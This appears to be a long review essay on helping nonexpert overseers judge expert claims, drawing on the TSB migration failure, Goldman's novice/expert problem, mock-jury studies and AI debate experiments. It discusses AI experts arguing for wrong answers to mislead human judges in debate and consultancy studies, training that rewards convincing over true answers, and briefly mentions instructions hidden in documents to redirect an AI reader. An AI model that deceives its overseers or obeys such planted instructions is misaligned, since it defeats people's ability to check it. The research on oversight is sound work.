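# AI assistants that help nonexpert overseers question experts' claims

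## Why laypeople struggle to check experts, and what an assistant could do

Company boards, courts and regulators often have to accept or reject claims that their members lack the knowledge to check. For example, a bank's chief information officer tells a director that a new computer system is ready for the bank's customers. Unlike the officer, the director has never built or tested such a system, but she and the rest of the board must vote on whether to move customers onto it. An AI assistant might help her question the officer's claim, but it would be of little use if it also led her to doubt everything else the officer told her.

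In April 2018, the directors of TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, were assured by their chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, that the supplier building the bank's new platform, SABIS, was prepared. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), which explains why the British bank regulator fined Abarca, his assurance relied on a letter from SABIS. The supplier wrote that it was confident, that some tests were unfinished, and that it had received or expected confirmations from its own suppliers. Parts of the letter described what SABIS intended to do rather than work it had finished, and the suppliers had attached caveats to their confirmations. Abarca referred to the letter in one paragraph of his own attestation, but the board papers did not include the letter itself.

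The platform failed almost as soon as it went live. TSB took until December to return to normal and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England, which includes the regulator. Abarca was fined £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier, not for dishonesty. The law firm Slaughter and May concluded, in a review reported by The Independent, that the system was "neither stable nor complete" when the board approved the move, and that the directors had not raised certain "common sense challenges". Past and present TSB executives criticised parts of that review, according to City A.M.'s *TSB IT meltdown*. It is also easier to think of good questions in hindsight, such as whether the supplier was ready or only expected to be.

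In this situation the director is the overseer, the person who must accept or reject a claim without the expertise to check it directly. The officer is the expert, who makes the claim and knows more about the subject than the overseer, but may be mistaken or misleading. The expert can also be an AI system. The assistant is an AI system that helps the overseer judge the expert's claim.

TSB's directors had not seen the supplier's letter. This was an information gap, which arises when the expert has seen evidence that the overseer has not. Even with the letter and the test results, many of the directors would probably have struggled to say whether SABIS had run the right tests. That would have been a skill gap, where the overseer can see the evidence but cannot evaluate it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers both gaps. Some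 of its experiments hid an article from the AI judge, and others gave a weaker AI judge the same material as a stronger AI expert. One document can close an information gap if somebody knows to ask for it, but an assistant cannot read what the expert has kept back. An assistant can provide skill that the overseer lacks, but she then has to decide how far to trust it.

### The novice and the two experts

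The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The question is old. Plato has Socrates wonder whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject that she would trust enough to use, and no time to become an expert herself. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that such a person's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that she might still have five sources of evidence:

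- the arguments that the two experts give;
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and it gives her some reason to think that the first expert knows more. He warns that polish and speed are poor signs of knowledge, since a well-coached witness has both. An assistant could track unanswered points and put jargon into plain words. It could also supply objections when no second expert is present, as is usual on a board.

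Agreement among experts can count for less than it seems to, because some may simply be following others. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who began at even odds should move to two to one. A second expert with the same record who investigates separately doubles the odds again, to four to one. But if the second expert merely follows the first, and does so just as often when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds stay at two to one. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to prove the general result. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that the principle is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. They disagree about whether a dependent opinion can ever add weight, but a practical worry about AI remains either way. *Architecting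 Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems with overlapping training data may converge, and that several could produce what looks like independent agreement. An overseer who puts the same question to three AI models should not assume that she has three independent opinions. An assistant could help by tracing whether concurring reports all go back to one source.

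An assistant can look up an expert's qualifications and how others have assessed them in print. The assistant's own verdict on the expert deserves no more trust than its standing in the field justifies, and the overseer would need evidence of that standing too.

*Interests.* Goldman thinks information about experts' interests is often among the easier kinds for a novice to get. He cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, list conflict-of-interest audits among the services an AI could offer a layperson facing a lawyer, doctor or broker. In the TSB case, an assistant could have reminded the directors that Abarca had run the supplier's Spanish company before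 he joined the bank. That would have given them a reason to look more closely at the assurance, though it would not have told them whether the platform worked.

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Most people cannot judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but anyone can check it on the day. A novice who sees many such predictions come true can infer that the astronomer is an expert without becoming one. But novices rarely have the record to hand, and a juror cannot go out and collect one. AI could help most here, because compiling and checking a record is largely clerical work. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes a tool that would gather a person's past statements, check facts against primary sources and predictions against events, and score the result.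 Forethought put the cost at between a few cents and some hundreds of dollars per person, and acknowledged that vague claims are hard to score. TSB's directors would not have needed such a tool. The bank had already moved a few services to the new platform, and the Prudential Regulation Authority noted that it had met problems with each of these early moves.

The later paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe: assess the issue yourself, or assess the reliability of the people testifying. Goldman and his successors chose the second because the first looked hopeless for a novice. An assistant that can read test results makes the first somewhat less hopeless, but the novice cannot check the assistant either. Goldman ended by asking what "communicational intermediaries" might replace blind trust with justified belief, and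 an AI assistant is an obvious candidate. Its track record is fairly easy to produce, unlike that of most human advisers, because someone can run it on several hundred old claims with known outcomes and count how often it was right.

### Four ways to mislead and five jobs for an assistant

An expert can mislead an overseer in several ways, sometimes without lying or meaning to. The most obvious is a false statement, such as saying that a system passed a test it failed. The expert can also leave out something that would have changed the overseer's mind, such as a supplier's hedged letter that is missing from the board papers. Selective framing uses true statements to give a wrong impression. "The system passed 98% of its tests" may be accurate even though every failure involved many customers logging in at once. An argument may also be too complicated to follow, as when one of its thirty steps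 is wrong and nobody in the room can tell which. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such cases obfuscated arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

What an assistant should do depends on which of these problems the overseer faces. If the expert is omitting information, the assistant's natural job is to suggest questions. The director needs no knowledge of computing to ask, "Which of these confirmations describe finished work, and may we see them?" The judgment remains hers, but she also has to make sense of the answer herself.

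An assistant that looks for flaws has to engage more with the expert's subject, because it reads the claim and the evidence and points out weaknesses. Of the assistant's possible jobs, this one most directly helps when the overseer lacks the expert's skills or the argument has thirty steps. The danger is that almost any sound technical report contains something to criticise, and a director given a list of eleven flaws may not know that ten are trivial.

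An assistant can also argue the other side, making the best case for delay whether or not delay is wise. Marchal and colleagues suggest an AI "devil's advocate" for teams that have slipped into groupthink. This can bring out facts that a one-sided presentation obscured, but the opposing case can be persuasive even when the expert is right.

Fact-checking is a narrower task, in which the assistant compares a statement with the written record. One example is Forethought's idea of a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the claim. Fact-checking works well on false statements and misquoted sources, but badly when the relevant information was never written down.

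The remaining job is summarising, which some directors already use AI to do. A two-page summary of a 400-page board pack may help a director find the one paragraph that matters, but it may equally omit that paragraph, adding to anything the experts left out.

In each of these jobs, the overseer can go wrong by ignoring good help or accepting bad help. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and she could have caught the error. Marchal and colleagues warn that people who leave their questioning to a machine may gradually lose the habit of it. They also describe attacks in which someone hides instructions to an AI in a document it will read, which is a risk when the expert supplies the documents.

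### How to tell whether an assistant helps

An overseer needs sensitivity, the ability to reject misleading claims while still accepting sound ones. The number of misleading claims she catches does not measure this on its own, because an overseer who rejects everything catches them all. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes a related idea, "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything.

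Suppose a director hears 100 claims, of which 75 are sound and 25 misleading. If she accepts them all, she is right 75 times. Her 75% accuracy is the deference baseline, which is what an overseer would get by always accepting the answer of the expert or AI adviser. The table compares it with three other decision patterns. Half claims in the table are averages.

| What the director rejects | Misleading claims rejected | Sound claims accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
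|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 40% of misleading claims, 10% of sound ones | 10 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| 40% of misleading claims, 20% of sound ones | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 30% of both | 7.5 | 52.5 | 60 |

The last row shows blanket scepticism, where the director trusts every expert less, whether or not the claim is sound. She catches some misleading claims but does far worse than if she had accepted every claim. In the row above, she rejects misleading claims twice as often as sound ones, so she can partly tell them apart, yet she still falls below the baseline of accepting everything. Sound claims are three times as common as misleading ones here, so she must reject misleading claims at more than three times the rate of sound ones to beat that baseline. The required ratio rises as experts get better, and with 90 sound claims in 100 it must exceed nine to one.

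The score treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but they seldom are. A needless month's delay may do much less harm than a failed migration. If accepting a misleading claim were five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the 40% and 20% rejection rates would beat accepting every claim. Rejecting every claim would also beat it, but no company could run that way. It is therefore better to know both rejection rates than only the total.

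A yes or no also doesn't show how sure the overseer was. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a director is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which she gives an 80% chance of being sound should be sound. This matters because a director who knows she is unsure can postpone the vote or pay for a second opinion. An assistant that made her more confident without making her more accurate would make her less likely to do either.

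### Debate, consultancy and an AI in the expert's place

In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a human participant or a model, decides which answer is right. Experimenters hope that each expert will expose what the other has misstated or left out, making a lie harder to defend than to refute. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, whom the experimenters assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Consultancy serves as a comparison, showing how well the judge does without an opposing expert to object.

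*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and consultancy on people. In consultancy, the expert argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would be right 50% of the time. Always deferring to a company officer who is usually right would give much higher accuracy, which would be harder to beat. Open consultancy is closer to a boardroom because the expert chooses which answer to argue for.

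Much of this research comes from people worried about cases where the expert is an AI system. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and if raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one, the training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true. AISI defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding desired behaviour in AI systems when humans cannot judge that behaviour efficiently. Proposed methods include giving the rater an AI assistant and having strong models debate each other.

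A board can't set up a debate between experts as easily as an AI developer can set one up between models. The developer can run two equally skilled and informed copies of the same model and have one attack the other's answer. A board has only one chief information officer, so it would have to hire a second expert or argue the other side with an AI whose only information about the company comes from its papers.

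## Mock juries hearing flawed expert testimony

Courts were helping laypeople judge expert claims long before AI. A lawyer cross-examines the other side's expert in front of the jury, and may call a second expert to contradict the first. An AI assistant might do similar jobs, looking for flaws and arguing the other side. Psychologists have tested cross-examination and opposing experts on mock jurors, volunteers who read, hear or watch a staged trial and then give a verdict.

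Real trials rarely show whether the jury was right to believe an expert, so experimenters write the testimony themselves. Some volunteers hear about a sound study, and others hear about the same study with a flaw added. If a lawyer's questions make jurors more sensitive to flaws, jurors should lose more trust in the flawed study than in the sound one. An equal loss of trust in both would mean the questions only made jurors more sceptical in general.

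### What the Supreme Court expected in Daubert

The US Supreme Court relied on this kind of help in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Since the 1920s, many American court judges had admitted scientific evidence if scientists in the field generally accepted it. The Court told them to decide for themselves whether the science was relevant and reliable. They could consider whether a theory was falsifiable, whether other scientists had reviewed the research, how often the method produced errors and whether the field accepted it. If a judge still admitted weak science, the justices expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the harm. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing these expectations and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

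The judges and attorneys who run these safeguards also have trouble with the science. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes experiments by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera (2019), who gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a summary of a case in which a psychologist had measured someone's intelligence. In the sound version, she used a highly reliable test (one that gives consistent results) and had no expectation about the score. In the flawed versions, either she knew what result to expect or the test was less reliable. Judges were about as willing to admit the flawed testing as the sound testing, and rated its quality no lower. Attorneys rated the less reliable test lower, but neither flaw affected whether they would try to exclude the evidence.

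In an earlier study by Kovera and two colleagues, 95% of attorneys said they would try to exclude the opposing expert, whether or not the research was sound. They seldom planned to ask about flaws in the research design, and when they did, they questioned the good study as often as the bad ones. Objections like these can't help a juror tell sound research from flawed research, and neither could objections from an AI assistant that found serious fault with every report.

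### Flaws that jurors notice and flaws they miss

Some flaws in a study are much easier to see than others. A study of a treatment lacks a control group if it has no untreated people to compare with those who were treated. It has a confound if the groups also differ in some other way that could explain the result. Experimenter bias can arise when the person taking the measurements knows which result the researchers hope for.

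*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) tested whether 223 community members eligible for jury service would notice a missing control group, a confound or experimenter bias in an expert's study. They read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. They rated the study lower when it had no control group than when it was sound, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had examined the same flaws in 2009. In a review for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera writes that jurors in that line of research overlooked all three, while Chorn and Kovera write that mock jurors do notice missing control groups. Probably some jurors notice a missing control group and very few notice the other two flaws.

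Cross-examination has had a similar record. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) used it to draw attention to poor construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it is supposed to. A questionnaire meant to measure stress, for example, might mostly record how busy people are. Their jurors were undergraduates hearing a case about a hostile workplace. The law professor Valerie Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reports that the cross-examination made them no more sensitive to the quality of the expert's evidence. In Austin and Kovera (2015), a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors see the problem with a missing control group. That flaw may be more familiar, since 60% of American adults in a national survey cited by Hans could identify the value of a control group.

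Chorn and Kovera then tried cross-examination about the intelligence testing with 192 mock jurors. Some jurors heard the psychologist admit that her results could be biased because she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes. Others heard her explain that she had tested every student without knowing what scores to expect. She also described the test's reliability as excellent to some jurors and average to others. None of this helped jurors evaluate the testing. The experimenters acknowledge that their questions may have been ineffective, although they could not see what else a cross-examination could include.

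The result has some weaknesses as evidence that cross-examination fails. "Average" reliability does not sound like a reason to reject a test, so a juror who was not swayed by the word may not have made much of a mistake. The sample was also fairly small. With at least four versions of the trial, an average of no more than 48 people heard each one, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The jurors' response to the admission of bias is harder to explain away, because the expert said outright that her results might be invalid.

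Even when people recognise good research, they may not use it in their verdict. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave volunteers a glossary of research terms and made them pass a comprehension check. The volunteers then read short criminal cases in which a study of false memories gave some reason to doubt the evidence against the suspect. There were four groups of about 90 people each, two of laypeople and two of people with doctorates. In the first experiment, laypeople rated their confidence in a study of about 1,000 people at 68 out of 100, compared with 53 for a study of about ten. Neither they nor the people with doctorates changed their guilt ratings to match.

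This may have been rational, since someone can fully believe that leading questions distort memory and still not know whether they distorted this witness's memory. Wiechert and colleagues also caution that their volunteers read brief summaries, with no opposing argument and nobody to discuss the case with. But an assistant that tells a director "this test sample was too small" may run into the same difficulty, because she has to know what the small sample means for her decision.

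### When a second expert disagrees

Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) tested the other main safeguard, contrary evidence. Community members acting as jurors read a case in which a defence expert relied on high- or low-quality research. Some read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from an opposing prosecution expert, who criticised the defence expert's methods in only some versions.

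According to Hans, the prosecution's expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and regardless of the quality of the defence research. Hans adds that jurors did see some difference between the high-quality and low-quality research, but the prosecution's expert did not help them distinguish the two any better.

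In Kovera's explanation, hearing a contradiction led jurors to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and so to doubt both experts. Their doubt is understandable, since disagreement between qualified people is some evidence that a question is unsettled. However, it means that a party with a weak case can gain by hiring someone to disagree. Experiments with AI debaters have to deal with the same possibility, because a judge who hears two confident arguments may conclude that nobody knows the answer.

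An opposing expert did better in a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, using a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in the first expert's study and show how they invalidated its conclusions. This helped jurors respond to the quality of the research, according to Kovera's review for the Association for Psychological Science. Many laypeople would struggle to work out on their own that a confound, for example, means a study doesn't support the expert's conclusion.

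Experiments on forensic evidence support the use of opposing experts more strongly. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) tested replies to a prosecution fingerprint expert on 1,716 jury-eligible adults. A defence expert could neutralise the fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor for a definite judgment, or that it ruled the defendant out. Hans reports that testimony about the method and its error rates was less effective. But in a 2024 experiment by Garrett and two colleagues, testimony about research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, concluded from the fingerprint study that a rebuttal expert could teach jurors about the evidence's limitations more reliably than cross-examination.

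Hans sets these results against Levett and Kovera's, but these results answer a somewhat different question. They show that a rebuttal can reduce the weight jurors give to forensic evidence. A helpful rebuttal would reduce it more for a smudged print than for a clear one, but a defence expert who wrongly called a clear print smudged might neutralise that evidence too.

### Questions about substance, followed by discussion

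The best evidence that human help can produce sensitivity comes from *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017). The experimenters put 192 American students into 32 juries of six and played them an audio recording of a trial in which the plaintiff blamed his colon cancer on chemicals called PCBs at his workplace. One expert had run a strong study on rats, with a control group, a realistic way of giving the dose and publication after peer review. The other expert's study had none of these strengths and reached the opposite conclusion. The experimenters varied which side had the strong study, so jurors could not do well just by favouring the worker or the company.

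Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer question the weak expert about the flaws in his study. Each juror gave a verdict, discussed the case with the rest of the jury for up to half an hour and then gave a verdict again. The table shows the jurors' average ratings of the experts' credibility on a scale from 1 to 6.

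| Questions to the weak expert | Discussion | Strong expert | Weak expert | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credentials, fees and record | Before | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Credentials, fees and record | After | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus flaws in his study | Before | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus flaws in his study | After | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated the two experts almost equally before deliberating. Afterwards they rated the strong expert higher and the weak one much lower. This differs from the general scepticism in Levett and Kovera's experiment. Salerno and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found cross-examination useless because their jurors never deliberated.

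Salerno and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In earlier research, flaws in a study had swayed jurors who scored high on this measure but not those who scored low. The researchers recruited students from the top and bottom thirds of scores. After questions about the flaws, discussion made both groups more accurate. After questions about only credentials and fees, low scorers seemed to become less accurate during discussion, though the decline narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The plain averages give less support to this contrast between the two kinds of questioning, because accuracy rose by about 1.2 points during discussion after either kind, on a 22-point scale that combined verdict and confidence.

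A bigger problem is that the lawyers raised scientific objections only to the weak study, so the experiment can't show whether jurors recognised a good criticism or would have believed any criticism that sounded scientific. The attorney study found that real lawyers plan to attack good research as often as bad. A fairer test would have a lawyer also raise trivial or mistaken objections to the strong study. The same test would suit an AI assistant, because it will sometimes criticise a sound claim.

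Good questioning did not lead many whole juries to the right verdict either. Only 13 of the 32 agreed on the verdict that fitted the stronger science, and the rest chose the wrong one or failed to agree. When jurors discussed the experts, 80% of their comments were about the substance of the testimony. But juries that spent a larger share of those comments on things like credentials and fees were more likely to get the verdict right, although this result was only just statistically significant. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had understood the science used these simpler points to persuade those who had not.

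In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) presented a hypothetical case to jurors at a county courthouse. The key prosecution witness was a forensic odontologist, an expert who matches teeth to bite marks. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict when he admitted either that his interpretation rested on subjective judgment or that he had seen information about the case that was irrelevant to his task but could have biased him.

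Most people know from ordinary life that it is hard to judge fairly after hearing one side's story. This admission therefore differs from the similar one that made no difference in Chorn and Kovera's experiment, where the psychologist's problem was connected with how she had chosen whom to test. Thompson and Scurich compared jurors who heard the admissions with jurors who heard nothing about the subject, so their result shows that belief fell but does not by itself show sensitivity. They suggest that examiners can protect themselves by working without the irrelevant information. If so, the same questions would hurt a careful examiner less than a careless one, which would be sensitivity.

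Jurors may mistake an expert's independence for accuracy. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* describes an experiment in which 275 mock jurors watched a video of a medical malpractice trial. Some heard from a blinded expert, who did not know which side had hired him. Such an expert doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for whichever side he supported. The experimenters had written the case with negligent medical care, so a blinded expert for the defence moved jurors away from the right answer. Outside an experiment, an expert with no side to please should be right more often. Trusting him more is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't replace examining what he says.

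### Experts who testify together

In Australia, opposing experts commonly give evidence at the same time, which is called concurrent testimony or hot-tubbing. They first meet and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. Then they testify together about the disagreements and can question each other. In principle, this should save a layperson much work, since she can ignore whatever the experts agree on and hear an immediate answer to each objection. However, Australian courts do not use it in jury trials, according to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016). Most of what we know about its effect on jurors therefore comes from experiments.

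A project report on the grants website Grantome describes one set of experiments, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Community members watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. Jurors tended to side with the expert who had better credentials, however strong the evidence was, when the experts testified separately, but credentials made no difference when the experts testified together. Jurors also responded to the strength of the evidence, but the report includes no finding that they responded to it more when the experts testified together.

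*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) reported less encouraging results. The study, which also used an insanity case, tested 150 people called for jury service. Jurors understood the testimony no better when the experts appeared together, and their verdicts did not change. Their existing views of the insanity defence had more influence than the format did.

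The format also did not make experts less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluate a defendant for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Those working for the prosecution held the defendant much more responsible than those working for the defence, and preparing a joint report did not narrow the gap. Only 48 of the 93 participants stayed until the testimony, but the difference between the two sides was very large. The Grantome report found less bias among experts appointed by the court. In the experiment by Krauss and colleagues, court appointment did not change jurors' verdicts.

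### Transcripts, student volunteers and real juries

Many of these volunteers read a few pages alone and gave a verdict with no consequences. Reading the testimony kept them from being distracted by a witness's tone of voice or demeanour, but they also missed the days of repetition and explanation that might teach a juror something. If discussion matters as much as Salerno and colleagues believe, experiments without it underestimate what cross-examination can do. In another respect the studies probably overestimate it, because psychologists wrote the scientifically informed questions and the average lawyer would ask worse ones.

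Using students as mock jurors is a smaller concern than it may seem. Salerno and colleagues cite recent work that found negligible differences between students and other volunteers in most mock jury studies, though their own jurors averaged 19 years old and they wanted the experiment repeated with older people. Levett and Kovera also found these failures in community members, and Chorn and Kovera found them in working court judges.

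Research on real juries is more reassuring. Shari Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. Hans recounts that jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which a third were about causation and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. In recorded deliberations, jurors worked through the content of the testimony, and those who understood it best helped the others. In older research on thousands of American trials, judges said they would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of cases, and later studies found that agreement was no lower in complex trials.

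Those findings make it hard to dismiss jurors as lazy or easily impressed by credentials. They are weaker evidence that jurors can detect bad science, because a judge who misses the same flaw will agree with them. Jurors can also err because nobody gives them relevant information. In one asbestos trial that Hans describes, an expert for several plaintiffs testified that their lung disease was progressive. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. Scientific training would not have given the jurors the missing information, but a well-chosen question might have.

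Hans and her colleagues tested some simpler forms of help on mock jurors, who watched a video of a trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA evidence from hairs. Jurors who received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision, performed better. Letting jurors take notes or ask the experts questions made no difference, though the trial lasted only an hour. A juror who doesn't understand the evidence may not know what to ask, and these jurors had no one to suggest questions.

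## The New York University debates about stories the judge had not read

Mock jury researchers could tell a good decision from a bad one because they had written the testimony. AI researchers who study debate also need to know the right answer, and they need judges who can't work it out alone. Questions about a short story meet both needs, because people who have read the story can answer them and people who haven't must rely on what others tell them. A judge who hasn't read the story is in a similar position to a director who hasn't seen the supplier's letter.

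Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Language models were then too weak to argue, so the researchers used a game about pictures, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Two AI models saw an image of the digit 5. One claimed it was a 5 and the other claimed it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model. After six rounds, the weaker model named the right digit 89% of the time, versus 59% when it saw random pixels.

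### Arguments that did not help

The first tests of written arguments on human judges were disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both chose short excerpts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those arguing for the wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

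The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and others saw the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further and, if anything, made them less accurate.

One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, therefore added rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. They were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals, and right 75% of the time and wrong 17% of the time without them. The difference was not statistically significant.

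In both experiments, judges could look through the story for themselves. A judge with five minutes and a few well-chosen excerpts may not need an argument, so these results are less informative about an overseer who can't see the evidence at all.

### Two debaters and a judge who cannot see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. They used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. The judge saw two possible answers, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting.

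The judge began each debate by giving a probability to each answer, nearly always close to 50%. Two debaters who had read the story then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge could comment or ask questions, the debaters replied in turn, and the judge gave new probabilities. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software checked the quotations against the story and highlighted them, so the judge knew that those words appeared in it. The judge could end the debate after any round.

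In consultancy, the lone expert had twice as much space per turn, and the judge knew the expert was as likely to be defending the wrong answer as the right one.

One of the published debates was about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own plans. The debater defending the first answer, which was wrong, quoted Pashkov telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge's probability for the right answer fell from 50% to 30%, then rose to 60% and finally 99%. By then the judge had noticed that the later evidence contradicted the first debater's account and that this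 debater had not contested the evidence.

In a consultancy on the same question, the expert also argued for the wrong answer and quoted the same remark about a disturbance. This time nobody mentioned the invoice, and the judge chose wrongly. The quotation was genuine in both sessions but selectively framed. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the difference, so the transcripts don't show how often it occurs.

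The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. They met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and to share tactics, such as asking a consultant for more of the text around a quotation. This experience made them unusually good overseers. Most company directors, for example, have never practised misleading someone about a document or discussed how to catch people who do.

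### The price of another round

Judges competed for the best average score. Each score was log2(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer at the end and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. One who stops immediately at 80% scores −0.32 if she is right and −2.32 if she is wrong, and at 99% she scores −6.64 if she is wrong.

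This rule rewards judges for stating what they believe. A calibrated judge who is 80% sure expects to score 0.8 × −0.32 + 0.2 × −2.32, or about −0.72, and stating any other probability would lower her expected score. If she were 85% sure, she would expect about −0.61. A round that she expects to leave her 85% sure of one answer or the other therefore adds about 0.11 to her expected score, more than twice the 0.05 deducted for it.

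Without a penalty for extra rounds, a judge could keep asking questions until the debaters had quoted most of the story, leaving no information gap to study. The penalty was small enough that a judge who was 90% confident should have continued if they expected another round to add just two percentage points. Many judges still stopped too soon, perhaps because another round also took time and effort.

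### What the judges got right and wrong

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the experts, but all the judges were human.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Right answers | Average score | Average rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 2.7 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 4.0 |
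| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). A gap that large would be fairly unusual if the two formats were equally good, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers added consultancy only in June, after some participants had changed. When they allowed for differences between judges, the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

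Judges in consultancy scored worse than their accuracy suggests. Those who questioned a human consultant averaged −1.24, though they could have scored −1 by answering 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their average by at most 0.2, so even without it they would have done no better than −1. They were right fairly often, but they were too confident when they were wrong. Debate improved calibration, but judges were still overconfident. When debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

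Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less deceptive, and judges gave the right answer in 87% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong one. When it argued for the right answer, judges were correct in only 74% of sessions. Michael and colleagues suggest that a bad lie is easy to spot, whereas a judge who hasn't caught a lie may still suspect that there is one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It often ignored its opponent's points, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. These were weaknesses of a 2023 model, and today's models may lie more convincingly.

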